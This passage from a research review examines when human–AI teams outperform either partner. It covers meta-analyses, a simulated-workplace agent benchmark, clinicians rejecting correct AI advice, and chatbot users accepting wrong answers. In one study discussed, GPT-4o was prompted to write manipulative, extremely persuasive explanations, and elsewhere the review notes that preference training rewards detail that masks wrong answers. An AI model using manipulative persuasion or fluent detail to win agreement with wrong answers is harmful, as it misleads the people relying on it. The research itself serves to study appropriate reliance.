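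The experiments also differ from ordinary work. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) recorded how each experiment in the same 74 papers was set up. All 370 comparisons came from laboratory or online settings. The typical participant judged 30 cases in a single session, with no practice, and never found out which answers were right. A doctor or an analyst who uses the same system for months has far more opportunity to learn where it fails.

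Only 10 of the 74 papers gave participants this feedback. Berger and colleagues estimate that teams with both explanations and feedback beat their better member by 0.30, while those with explanations but no feedback fell short by 0.31. They infer that explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, but the confidence interval for the positive estimate includes zero, and the estimate rests on 24 comparisons from four papers. In one of those papers, the 2021 experiment, teams with feedback achieved complementary performance just as well without explanations. No experiment in the collection gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so feedback may have coincided with other good design choices.

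The AIs tested are also dated. Most were image classifiers, text classifiers or simpler statistical models, and in some experiments researchers only simulated an AI. Results improved from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to +0.11 for those published in the first half of 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues saw this as a possible sign of progress and recommended more work with generative AI, which produces text and images.

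### Later syntheses

The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. They had AI agents find the papers, read them and extract the results, and they plan to keep adding studies. By 26 October 2026 the collection had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. Teams outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better partner by 0.35. The improvement between 2020 and 2023 has therefore not continued, at least in this literature.

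That second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most of the papers didn't test the AI alone. The researchers also accepted only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to describe models at least a generation old. To check the automated method, they had a model from a different developer review random samples of 30 papers. Its results matched 90% of the first screening decisions and 83% of the final decisions on which papers to include, and it found no errors in the extracted numbers. The researchers acknowledge that these samples are small.

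Two results differ from those of 2024. Experiments that divided the work between person and AI had better results relative to both the person alone and the better partner. Experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed a larger gain over the person alone, but people may simply have followed a more accurate AI more often. This gain would support explanations as a route to complementary performance only if it also appeared relative to the better partner. Vaccaro and colleagues describe both results as exploratory. They tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways.

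*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison because it covers only explanations. This meta-analysis pooled 27 articles on classification tasks. People who received advice with an explanation did better than people with no help, but only slightly better than people who received the advice alone. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it highlighted important inputs, showed similar examples or described what would have changed the AI's answer. Studies at higher risk of bias reported larger benefits, so even this small gain may be an overestimate.

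Reviews that do not separate advice from explanation can give a much more favorable impression. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found 34 studies that measured clinicians' decisions; 23 reported better diagnoses and four reported no significant change. Many of the 34 compared clinicians before and after they received help. In one, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with an AI whose output included a heatmap, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the heatmap from that of the AI's diagnosis. The review also found that explanations increased trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments.

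There is also evidence that conversation can produce gains that a single piece of advice does not. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people who worked on questions with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. On questions that GPT-4o could not solve alone, they also did better than they had unaided, so they were not just copying its answers. The paper attributes this to skill in drawing useful information out of the AI, checking for errors and judging how far to rely on it. The result is an exception to the average, though GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is well behind the models of late 2026.

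### When the AI is far stronger

If relative skill decides whether a team succeeds, improvements in AI should make complementary performance rarer. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an AI answers 94 of 100 questions correctly, and a person reviewing its work corrects a share c of the six errors but spoils a share r of the 94 right answers. The change in the number of correct answers is

6c − 94r

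To improve on the AI's accuracy, the person must overturn wrong answers at almost 16 times the rate of right ones. A reviewer who corrects half of the six errors cancels that gain by also overturning just over 3% of the right answers. With the beer-review AI, which was right 84% of the time, the required ratio was only about five.

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) offers recent evidence on how people compare with much stronger models. It places an AI agent in a job at a simulated company for one working day, with email, files and colleagues played by language models. The agent does ordinary work, such as updating a schedule and telling the right people. A separate model grades each day against a list of checks, including things the agent must not do, such as promising a customer something a manager hasn't yet approved. Fifty-four professionals in business and financial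 operations also did some of these jobs.

Thirty-three of the professionals worked with an AI assistant on a set of 28 tasks and met 58.7% of the checks. On the same tasks, the best model working alone, OpenAI's Astra 6.2, met 93.7%, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 met 89.3%. At face value, a company would do much better to give these tasks to the model than to a person with an assistant.

But the assistant was weaker than those models. It ran on the earlier Astra 6, could not open spreadsheets or documents, and could take only a limited number of actions. The people were also new to the company and worked against a clock that ran at eight times normal speed, whereas a model lost no extra time by reading more. The gap of 35 points shows how much more the strongest models could do alone than people could with limited help under these conditions. It does not show that a person would make Astra 6.2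 worse, because nobody worked with Astra 6.2.

A smaller part of the study comes closer to comparing a team with its own AI. Twenty-one people each did eight tasks, half with the assistant and half without. Astra 6 also did the tasks alone at its highest effort setting. None of the tasks needed spreadsheets, so the assistant's limits mattered less.

| Eight tasks | Checks met | Days with every check met |
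|---|---:|---:|
| People alone | 39.6% | 6.2% |
| People with the assistant | 59.6% | 24.4% |
| Astra 6 alone | 70.0% | 8.6% |
| Astra 6.2 alone | 79.1% | 54.0% |

The assisted people met a much larger share of checks than people alone, but a smaller share than Astra 6. They had a larger share of faultless days than both. The second measure is arguably more relevant at work, since a single unauthorised promise can spoil an otherwise good day. However, the researchers chose tasks that models mostly fail, and Astra 6 was one of the models they used to select them. Both choices would lower its number of faultless days. The result is a reason to run a fair comparison, with the same model as both assistant and competitor, but it doesn't prove that these teams achieved complementary performance.

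Strong models still make errors that someone has to catch. On the full benchmark of 100 tasks, Astra 6.2 completed 84% without fault at least once in three attempts, but only 50% in all three. It is less clear whether people would notice the faults. Participants whom Barres and colleagues asked to estimate their own scores guessed 27 points too high on average, and their estimates had no relation to their actual scores. On more than half of the days with an assistant, participants said it had done most or all of the work.

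Including a person may also be worthwhile even if the team makes more mistakes overall, provided that person prevents the rare errors that do most of the harm. Vaccaro and colleagues give radiology and bail decisions as examples. Unless the law requires a human decision in every case, the task is to find the cases where people still do better and route only those to them. CoworkerBench suggests that such cases may not form a neat category. Its human participants came closest to the models on checks of discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence. They passed 56% of these checks, compared with 57% for the average model, and Astra 6.2 also did better than they did.

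## Lack of trust: clinicians who rejected correct advice

When a team is less accurate than its AI, people may have accepted bad advice or rejected good advice, and final accuracy doesn't show which. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) uses seven medical data sets in which clinicians diagnosed each case before and after seeing an AI's advice, so both kinds of error can be counted. Three of the seven teams achieved complementary performance. In the other four, the clinicians rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice.

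### Three digits for each decision

Campagner and colleagues describe each decision with three digits, one each for the clinician's first answer, the AI's advice and the clinician's final answer, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The pattern 010 means that the clinician was wrong at first, the AI was right and the clinician's final answer was still wrong. Raees and Papangelis call this way of measuring reliance the dominance view, because it records how the AI influenced each decision for better or worse. The counts below come from an experiment in which radiologists read knee MRI scans.

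| Pattern | What happened | Decisions |
|---|---|---:|
| 111 | Both were right, and the person kept the answer | 947 |
| 110 | Both were right, but the person changed to a wrong answer | 11 |
| 101 | Only the person was right, and rejected the advice | 202 |
| 100 | Only the person was right, but accepted the advice | 21 |
| 011 | Only the AI was right, and the person accepted the advice | 46 |
| 010 | Only the AI was right, but the person rejected the advice | 238 |
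| 001 | Both were wrong, but the person changed to the right answer | 1 |
| 000 | Both were wrong, and so was the final answer | 82 |

The team's correct decisions are the four patterns that end in 1, and the AI's are the four with a 1 in the middle. If each pattern stands for its number of decisions, subtracting one total from the other gives

team − AI = (001 + 011 + 101 + 111) − (010 + 011 + 110 + 111)
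= (101 − 010) − (110 − 001)

The person's correct first answers are the four patterns that begin with 1, so in the same way

team − person = (001 + 011 + 101 + 111) − (100 + 101 + 110 + 111)
= (011 − 100) − (110 − 001)

A team achieves complementary performance exactly when both results are above zero.

The term 101 − 010 is the net benefit of rejecting advice, which is the right answers people kept minus the right advice they rejected. Campagner and colleagues call a positive value Human Correction. The term 011 − 100 is the net benefit of accepting advice, and they call a positive value Algorithmic Correction. The remaining term, 110 − 001, is the net harm people do by abandoning an answer that the AI shares. It is zero if people never change an answer after the AI agrees with it.

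In that simple case, a team achieves complementary performance if and only if it shows both kinds of correction. If people sometimes abandon a shared answer, both kinds of correction are still enough as long as those changes help at least as often as they hurt. When they hurt more often, each kind of correction must outweigh the net harm. If we know which partner is more accurate, we need to check only one equation. When the AI is more accurate, that is the first equation, because a team that beats the AI also beats the person.

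These conditions follow from arithmetic and hold for every possible data set, so the seven medical examples illustrate the theory but could not have refuted it. The conditions are useful because they identify the errors that take away a team's advantage. They also show that a team can do worse than the AI even if the person follows good advice and rejects bad advice more often than not. In the earlier example of 100 questions, both were right on 62, only the AI on 18, and only the person on 13. If the person had accepted 10 of the 18 correct recommendations and rejected 7 of the 13 wrong ones, the team would have scored 62 + 10 + 7 = 79, one less than the AI.

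### Radiologists who kept their wrong answers

In the knee experiment, 12 radiologists decided whether scans showed an abnormality. The AI was simulated, meaning that the researchers prepared its answers in advance and made about 80% of them correct. Across 1,548 decisions, the radiologists' first answers were right 76% of the time and their final answers 77% of the time. The equations show where the difference from the AI's 80% came from:

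team − AI = (202 − 238) − (11 − 1) = −46

team − person = (46 − 21) − (11 − 1) = +15

The radiologists rejected correct advice in 238 of the 284 cases where only the AI was right, or 84%. They accepted wrong advice in 21 of the 223 cases where only they were right, or 9%. Even if they had avoided all 21 errors, the team would have had 25 fewer correct answers than the AI. The team would have beaten the AI if the radiologists had accepted 93 of the 284 correct recommendations instead of 46.

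*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the loss caused by following an AI too rarely or too often from the loss caused by failing to tell good advice from bad. A rough version of this split is possible here. The radiologists followed the AI in 67 of their 507 disagreements with it. If they had picked those 67 at random, they would have settled about 231 disagreements correctly. They settled 248, about 17 more, so they had some ability to recognise good advice. But always following the AI would have settled 284, about 53 more than picking at random, so they lost more correct answers by following it so rarely than they gained through their judgement.

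A radiologist could not easily have noticed this loss, which becomes visible only across hundreds of decisions. When the radiologist and the AI disagreed, the AI was right only 56% of the time, so keeping one's own answer would have seemed reasonable in any single case.

### The three teams that beat both partners

The other data sets cover heart recordings (ECGs), X-rays of the spine and four kinds of endoscopy, in which a camera films the digestive tract. The rejection rate in the table covers only cases where the AI alone was right, and the acceptance rate covers only cases where the clinician alone was right.

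| Data set | Person | AI | Team | Correct advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 84% | 9% |
| ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 59% | 14% |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 63% | 15% |
| Endoscopy: inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 66% | 15% |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 19% | 10% |
| Endoscopy: colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 66% | 22% |
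| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 23% | 36% |

The AI was better than the person in all four failures and worse in all three successes, which matches the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the failures, clinicians rejected good advice about six to eleven times for every time they accepted bad advice. In three of them, as with the knee scans, the team would not have beaten the AI even if clinicians had accepted no bad advice. The exception is endoscopy for inflammation, where the team gave only 21 fewer correct answers than the AI in 4,480 decisions, a difference that could easily be chance.

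The X-ray team comes closest to the ideal. Its orthopaedists accepted 38 of 47 correct recommendations and rejected 45 of 50 wrong ones. They gained nine percentage points even though they 16 times abandoned a right answer that the AI had also given. But this is the smallest data set, with 288 decisions about 18 images, so a few unusual images could have produced much of the result.

The colitis team's success had less to do with good use of advice. Its clinicians rejected correct advice about as often as those in the inflammation study, and they accepted wrong advice more often. They were somewhat worse at separating good advice from bad than the clinicians who looked for bleeding, whose team failed. The two teams' results differed because the AI was three points less accurate than the clinicians on colitis but ten points more accurate on bleeding. More than half of the colitis team's small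 gain over unaided clinicians came from cases that the clinicians and the AI had both first got wrong. The AI's advice can't have supplied the right answer in those cases, so a second look at the video may have helped.

The colorectal result depends on how one scores the AI. Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, asked 21 endoscopists to classify lesions in 504 video clips. The AI's output could change from frame to frame, and the doctors reported what they took its overall opinion to be. The AI's 73% accuracy counts as errors all outputs that the doctors found uncertain or did not notice. By a calculation from the published figures, these outputs make up slightly more than half of the errors. Leaving them out raises the AI's accuracy to 85%. If the same output is read automatically instead, and uncertain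 results count as errors, the AI's accuracy is 79%, just below the team's 80%.

This scoring also affects the last column of the table, where a doctor who was right at first but wrong after an uncertain output from the AI counts as having accepted wrong advice. The 36% therefore probably overstates over-reliance.

### Does a strong AI stop people from correcting it?

Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which people come to rely too heavily on an AI that is much more accurate than they are and stop correcting its mistakes. Their evidence is that the AI was the better partner in all four cases and that none of the teams showed Human Correction.

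Clinicians working with a stronger AI gave up fewer of their own right answers, the opposite of what we would expect if this explanation were right. When the AI contradicted them, they kept between 85% and 91% of their right answers in the four failures, compared with 90%, 78% and 64% in the three successes. In the failures, they were still willing to overrule the AI, but they rejected good advice as well as bad. The term *Human Correction* is misleading here, because 101 − 010 can be negative even when people catch nearly every error they are able to catch. It was negative in these cases because 010 was so large.

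A strong AI is hard to beat even if people's behaviour doesn't change. In the bleeding study, only the AI was right in 1,025 cases and only the clinician in 485. To beat the AI, clinicians who kept all 485 of their right answers would still have had to accept its recommendation in more than half of the 1,025. The link between strong AIs and failed teams is therefore not evidence that people had stopped paying attention.

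Two of the experiments allow a more direct test because clinicians saw the AI's advice from the start in some of their decisions. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared these decisions with the ones in which clinicians had to answer before seeing the advice.

| Experiment | AI alone | Clinician answers first | Advice shown from the start |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
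| Knee MRI | 80% | 77% | 84% |
| ECG | 70% | 66% | 82% |

The teams outperformed the AI when they saw its advice from the start. The AI was just as accurate when they answered before seeing it, so its accuracy can't explain why they failed to outperform it then.

The ECG comparison is stronger because the researchers assigned readers to the procedures at random and the gap was 16 points. However, it involved only 44 readers and 20 recordings, and the first five recordings all came with correct advice. The knee figures are less certain. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), the original report of that experiment, gives an accuracy of 84–85% for radiologists who answered first and then saw advice without an explanation, and 73–80% when a heatmap was added. The later papers' 77% is hard to reconcile with these numbers, and the heatmaps may account for some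 of the loss in accuracy.

### Why people discount good advice

The effect of the order suggests *anchoring*, the tendency of people to stay close to their first answer. Cabitza and colleagues suspect that doctors who have committed to a diagnosis defend it when the AI disagrees. All seven studies collected the clinician's answer before showing the advice, partly because researchers need that answer to measure reliance. Designers also use this order to stop people from accepting advice without thinking. Asking for the clinician's answer first may therefore cause some of the under-reliance that the studies measured.

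The colorectal study is a partial exception. At least two weeks passed between a doctor's unaided diagnosis of a lesion and the diagnosis with advice, so the doctor probably no longer remembered the earlier answer. These doctors rejected only 23% of correct advice. But the orthopaedists who read spinal X-rays had no such gap and rejected even less, so committing to an answer can't be the whole explanation.

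*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 judgements from ten data sets, including skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection and the beer and book reviews from the 2021 experiment. When correct AI advice contradicted people's own judgement, they adopted it only 34% of the time. A second person who had judged the same cases without advice agreed with the AI's correct answer 71% of the time, so most of these cases were not too hard for people to get right.

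Anchoring may not explain the whole difference between 34% and 71%. The first person had by definition already made a mistake, and may have been less skilled or more easily misled by that case. But the comparison suggests that when the first person and the AI disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer could decide. In simulations with the existing data, this rule was more accurate than giving people advice in each of the ten data sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It requires a second opinion in 22–49% of cases.

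*Egocentric advice discounting* is the general habit of giving one's own opinion more weight than someone else's. People do it with human advisers too, so it need not involve distrust of machines. Doctors do not always do it. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) found that general practitioners assessing hypothetical patients gave, on average, equal weight to their own judgement and to estimates from a real cancer-risk calculator. However, a doctor can move a risk estimate part of the way towards the advice, while a yes-or-no diagnosis either changes or does not. A doctor who gives both opinions equal weight will therefore keep a wrong diagnosis whenever they feel surer of it than the AI seems to be of its advice.

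*Algorithm aversion* is a reaction to machines in particular. In experiments published in 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was better than the alternative. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* reviews later research. Giving people even slight control over the algorithm's output, or showing them that the algorithm can learn, reduces the aversion. Other experiments have found the opposite, *algorithm appreciation*, in which people prefer a machine's advice to a person's, particularly when they are not experts.

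A trivia tournament described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) shows this reaction to a visible error. The 23 players were experienced competitors, and each team chose two AI teammates, which could answer some questions on their own unless the team muted them. One AI heard the start of a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI. When teams muted an AI too early, they did so almost ten questions before the best moment on average. But most muting decisions came too late, so visible errors did not consistently make players distrustful.

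This aversion explains the clinical results less well, because people can see an AI make a mistake only if they learn the right answer. Reverberi and colleagues, for example, gave their endoscopists no feedback. A doctor who feels sure of a diagnosis may still take the AI's disagreement as proof that the AI is wrong, but the underlying cause is then the doctor's overconfidence.

Some direct evidence points to overconfidence. In *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors looked for signs of disease in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. They disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16% of all cases. Experts remained more confident than non-experts whether or not the AI was right, and when they changed their answers, they more often changed to a wrong one. Gor and colleagues likewise found that some of the strongest trivia teams underused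 the AI. When one of a team's two AIs repeated the team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

In the same tournament, players had no answer, or little confidence in one, about half of the time, and they adopted an AI's answer in 96% of those cases. Every team had to answer before seeing the advice, yet final accuracy was 81.7%, compared with 42.8% for the players alone. Even an ideal choice between the two AIs' answers would have scored 77.6%. Answering first does not prevent complementary performance if people recognise which of their answers are weak.

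The colorectal study also supports this. The doctors' confidence in their own diagnoses was a good guide to their accuracy, and their impression of the AI's confidence was a good guide to the AI's accuracy. They judged the AI's confidence partly by how steadily it displayed the same diagnosis as the video played. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 89% of the time if it seemed very confident and 28% of the time if it seemed very unsure. They had no explanation of the AI's reasoning. Reverberi and colleagues suggest that a clear sign of how reliable the AI is in each case may matter more than such an explanation.

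Simulated advice may lack signs of this kind, since its errors don't come from real difficulty in the image. Five of the seven data sets used simulated AIs. The two that used real ones, for spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions, had the lowest rates of rejected good advice, and both teams achieved complementary performance. Two data sets are too few to establish the cause, but doctors may reject good advice less often when it comes from the systems hospitals buy.

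### Is under-reliance the more common failure?

Berger and colleagues again provide the broadest evidence for this. In their data, the AI correctly contradicted the person in 21% of cases, and people rejected this advice 66% of the time. It wrongly contradicted the person in 13% of cases, and people accepted that advice 20% of the time. Under-reliance therefore led to about 14 wrong answers per 100 cases, and over-reliance to about three. The difference arose partly because the AI was right more often than wrong when it contradicted people, and partly because people rejected correct advice at a higher rate than they accepted wrong advice.

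That qualification matters because which problem looks larger can depend on how it is counted. Suppose an AI is right in 75 of 100 cases, and people reject 20 of the 75 correct recommendations and accept 10 of the 25 wrong ones. Under-reliance then causes twice as many errors as over-reliance, yet people accept 40% of the wrong advice and reject only 27% of the correct advice. The number of errors is the better measure of how much accuracy a team loses, while the percentages are more informative about how people respond when the AI errs.

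Doctors can also rely too much on advice. In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), 265 physicians assessed chest X-rays with advice that supposedly came from either an AI or a colleague. Physicians at every level of expertise often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, and they showed no particular aversion to the AI. The researchers suspect that physicians anchored on the advice and looked for features that confirmed it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations they saw, even though they reported less trust in them. The same paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on an AI and heavily on themselves.

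The evidence for under-reliance is therefore strongest among people who have already formed an answer in a field they know well, especially when the AI is more accurate than they are. It is weaker when people see the advice and the case together, or when they have no firm view of their own. People can also rely too much on chatbots. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who could consult an AI almost stopped admitting that they did not know an answer, although its advice was usually wrong.

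## Blind trust: chatbot answers, stated doubt and sources

People who ask a chatbot a question often have no answer of their own and may accept whatever it tells them. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested how readily people accept a chatbot's answers when nearly all of them are wrong. Their five experiments, published in July 2026, had 3,132 participants.

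### Wrong answers and the option to decline

Every participant got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Such details rarely appear in writing, so a language model trained mostly on text tends to invent them. The researchers used StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash because it got nearly all of these questions wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question, and a blank counted the same as "I don't know".

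In the first experiment, people could ask the live model each question. It failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the later experiments showed one of three recorded responses instead. People chose whether to ask for this advice, except in the last experiment, where it appeared automatically. Some participants in the last three experiments also gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining.

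| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1a: live AI | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded advice | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: confidence also rated | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid for accuracy | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3: no confidence ratings | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid, with reminders | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4: automatic advice | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
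| 4, paid, with reminders | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

A press article, *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026), combined the most striking of these results. It reported that willingness to say "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9% and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The "I don't know" figures come from experiment 1b, which had the largest fall of the five experiments. The accuracy figures pool the unpaid groups in experiments 2 to 4, and only experiment 2 measured confidence. But the direction was the same across the experiments, and every fall was large.

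The rise in confidence is also real, although people without the AI left more questions blank, which could have lowered their average confidence. Even if they had rated their confidence at zero for every blank, their average for the questions they answered would have been only about 36%.

With automatic AI advice and no payment, wrong answers rose from 38% to 92% of the total, while right answers fell from 27% to 7%. The advice must therefore have replaced some answers that people would have got right on their own, as well as leading them to guess where they would have left blanks.

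Most participants in the unpaid groups with AI probably just copied the chatbot's responses. Marcoccia and colleagues describe the recorded responses as incorrect, but two of the 18 contain an answer that their marking scheme accepts (a green turtle and a white uniform). Someone who copied every response would therefore have scored up to 11%, and the unpaid groups with AI scored between 7% and 11%.

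Payment made people somewhat more careful. They asked for advice on about 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in experiment 2, and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in experiment 3. Accuracy with the AI rose by five to seven percentage points. The researchers did not record whether people looked up answers elsewhere, so some of this gain may have come from a search engine. In experiments 3 and 4, payment also raised the share of declined questions by about five to nine points, with or without the AI. The researchers had predicted that AI advice would weaken this effect, but they found no sign that it did.

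Even so, people paid for accuracy would have done much better to leave every question blank, which would have cost them nothing. Under the payment rule, the average participant with automatic advice would have lost about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with 4 cents for the average participant without it. Larger sums might have had a larger effect, since the most anyone could gain or lose was 60 cents.

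### What a test with wrong advice can measure

When advice is usually good, people can sensibly save effort by following it without checking, and an experimenter can't easily tell this from blind trust. Using advice that is nearly always wrong avoids this problem, because following it almost always does harm. The design therefore isolates over-reliance. Under-reliance, the more common failure among the clinicians, can rarely occur because there is almost no correct advice to reject.

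The same feature prevents the experiments from showing the average effect of advice. If an AI is right in a share q of cases, that effect is

q × (gain from right advice) − (1 − q) × (loss from wrong advice)

The unpaid groups give a good estimate of the loss, about 18 percentage points, but not of the gain, because q was close to zero. Still, people who copy an AI score about as well as it does, so copying would have raised accuracy with any AI that was right on more than 27.5% of the questions. When the researchers put the six questions to GPT-5.5 in July 2026, five of its answers were acceptable under their marking scheme. People who copied its answers would have scored 83%, a large augmentation but not complementary performance.

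It is also debatable how unreasonable the participants were, since they did not know that the researchers had chosen questions to defeat the model. Someone whose chatbot usually answers film questions correctly had some reason to believe this one. That is a weaker excuse for being 76% confident in answers that were right 10% of the time, and weaker still when each error cost money. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested whether people give up saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

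### Persuasive explanations

The film advice was short, usually an answer with a sentence or two of invented detail. Language models can also write a full argument for their answer, which might help people judge whether the answer is right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people. Half predicted whether a student would pass a course, and the other half whether someone earned more than a certain income. Each person made 20 predictions from a table of facts, with advice from GPT-4o, and learned the right answer after each one.

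Some people saw only the model's prediction. The others also saw an explanation by GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked to be neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. The extremely persuasive explanations often used exaggerated and manipulative language. The text appeared word by word, as it does in a chatbot, to encourage people to read it.

People followed the AI most often when it gave a neutral explanation, significantly more often than when it gave only a prediction. They followed the extremely persuasive version less often, perhaps because they found it unconvincing. Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the four displays. Explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

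Flat accuracy needs careful reading here, because GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time on these tasks. If explanations made people follow both right and wrong predictions five percentage points more often, accuracy would change by

0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = +2 points

With 80 people seeing each display, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of this size. Such a gain would come from deferring more often, not from judging the advice better. The share of people who outscored the AI was 30% with the prediction alone and 31% with neutral explanations, but 23% and 24% with the two persuasive versions. These differences could be due to chance, and some people may have outscored the AI by luck, since each person made only 20 decisions. Nobody worked unaided, so the experiment can't show whether the AI helped.

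A rule of probability shows what an explanation would have to do to help people judge an answer. After someone reads it, the odds that the answer is right should be

odds before reading × P(this text | answer right) ÷ P(this text | answer wrong)

A language model can write fluently in support of a right or a wrong answer, so fluency by itself is almost no evidence that an answer is right. If fluent text is equally likely to accompany right and wrong answers, the likelihood ratio is one, and reading the text should not change the odds that the answer is right. People who treat fluency as a sign of knowledge become more confident in right and wrong answers alike.

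In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT why the right answer to a question was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. Participants rated from one to seven how well each response justified its answer. Explanations of right answers averaged 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers 5.51. Answers with neither an explanation nor links to sources scored below 3.

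Chatbots nevertheless explain themselves by default. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because developers train them on people's preferences, and people prefer longer, more detailed responses. If so, the training rewards length and detail, which make a wrong answer hard to recognise.

### Sources and contradictions

That experiment also tested whether links to sources could help. Its 308 participants each answered eight hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI named Theta answered half of the questions correctly. Each of its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to do their own searches, and they did not learn which answers were right.

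The last column below is a projection for an AI that is right 90% of the time, assuming that people respond to right and wrong answers at the same rates.

| Shown with the answer | Accuracy when AI right | Accuracy when AI wrong | Average in the experiment | Projected, AI 90% right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
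| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources on their own improved accuracy in both cases, which is what appropriate reliance requires. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of their benefit when the AI was wrong.

The best display therefore depends on how often the AI errs. On these figures, sources alone give the best result when the AI is right less than about 57% of the time, and sources with an explanation do better above that. But if the AI is right more than about 54% of the time, people using any of the four displays would do worse than the AI alone, so there would be no complementary performance. The projection is rough, because people might well follow a better AI more often, especially if they could see its record.

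Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and only 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When the AI was wrong, people who opened links were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them. The links may not explain all of this difference, because the people who opened them may have been more careful to begin with. Even among them, nearly two thirds gave the AI's wrong answer, although the links led to real pages that were mostly accurate and relevant. Questions took an average of 2.1 minutes when people opened links and 1.1 minutes when they didn't, and whether people check an answer depends partly on how much work it takes.

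People were also more confident in their final answers when a wrong chatbot answer came with links to sources than when it came on its own (5.43 against 4.92 on a seven-point scale), even though they agreed with it less often. One participant explained that answers with sources seemed more credible. Kim and colleagues, whose experiment used only good links, warn that irrelevant, broken or invented ones might therefore make over-reliance worse.

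Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. In the Brazil question, for example, Theta answered yes but put Brazil's population at 213 million and South America's at 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with the contradictory explanations 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong explanations that were consistent. This suggests that software could help by detecting and highlighting contradictions. But the comparison rests on three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so it is unclear how often people would reject a right answer because of one.

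In a smaller study with the real ChatGPT, the same researchers watched 16 people answer questions while thinking aloud. People agreed with ChatGPT's first response in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and in nine of the 13 where it was wrong. They could then question ChatGPT further with suggested prompts, such as asking it to explain why it might be wrong. They changed their answer in only three of the 47 cases, each time from wrong to right. In two of those three, ChatGPT had itself switched to the right answer.

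### When the AI says it is unsure

If readers take fluency as a sign of knowledge, an AI could state its doubt. In tests reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 88% of answers that began "I'm sure it's" and still relied on 68% of those that began with the neutral "I would answer it's", but on only 4% of those that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Doubt this strong makes people reject nearly every answer, so it helps only if the AI expresses it when it is likely to be wrong.

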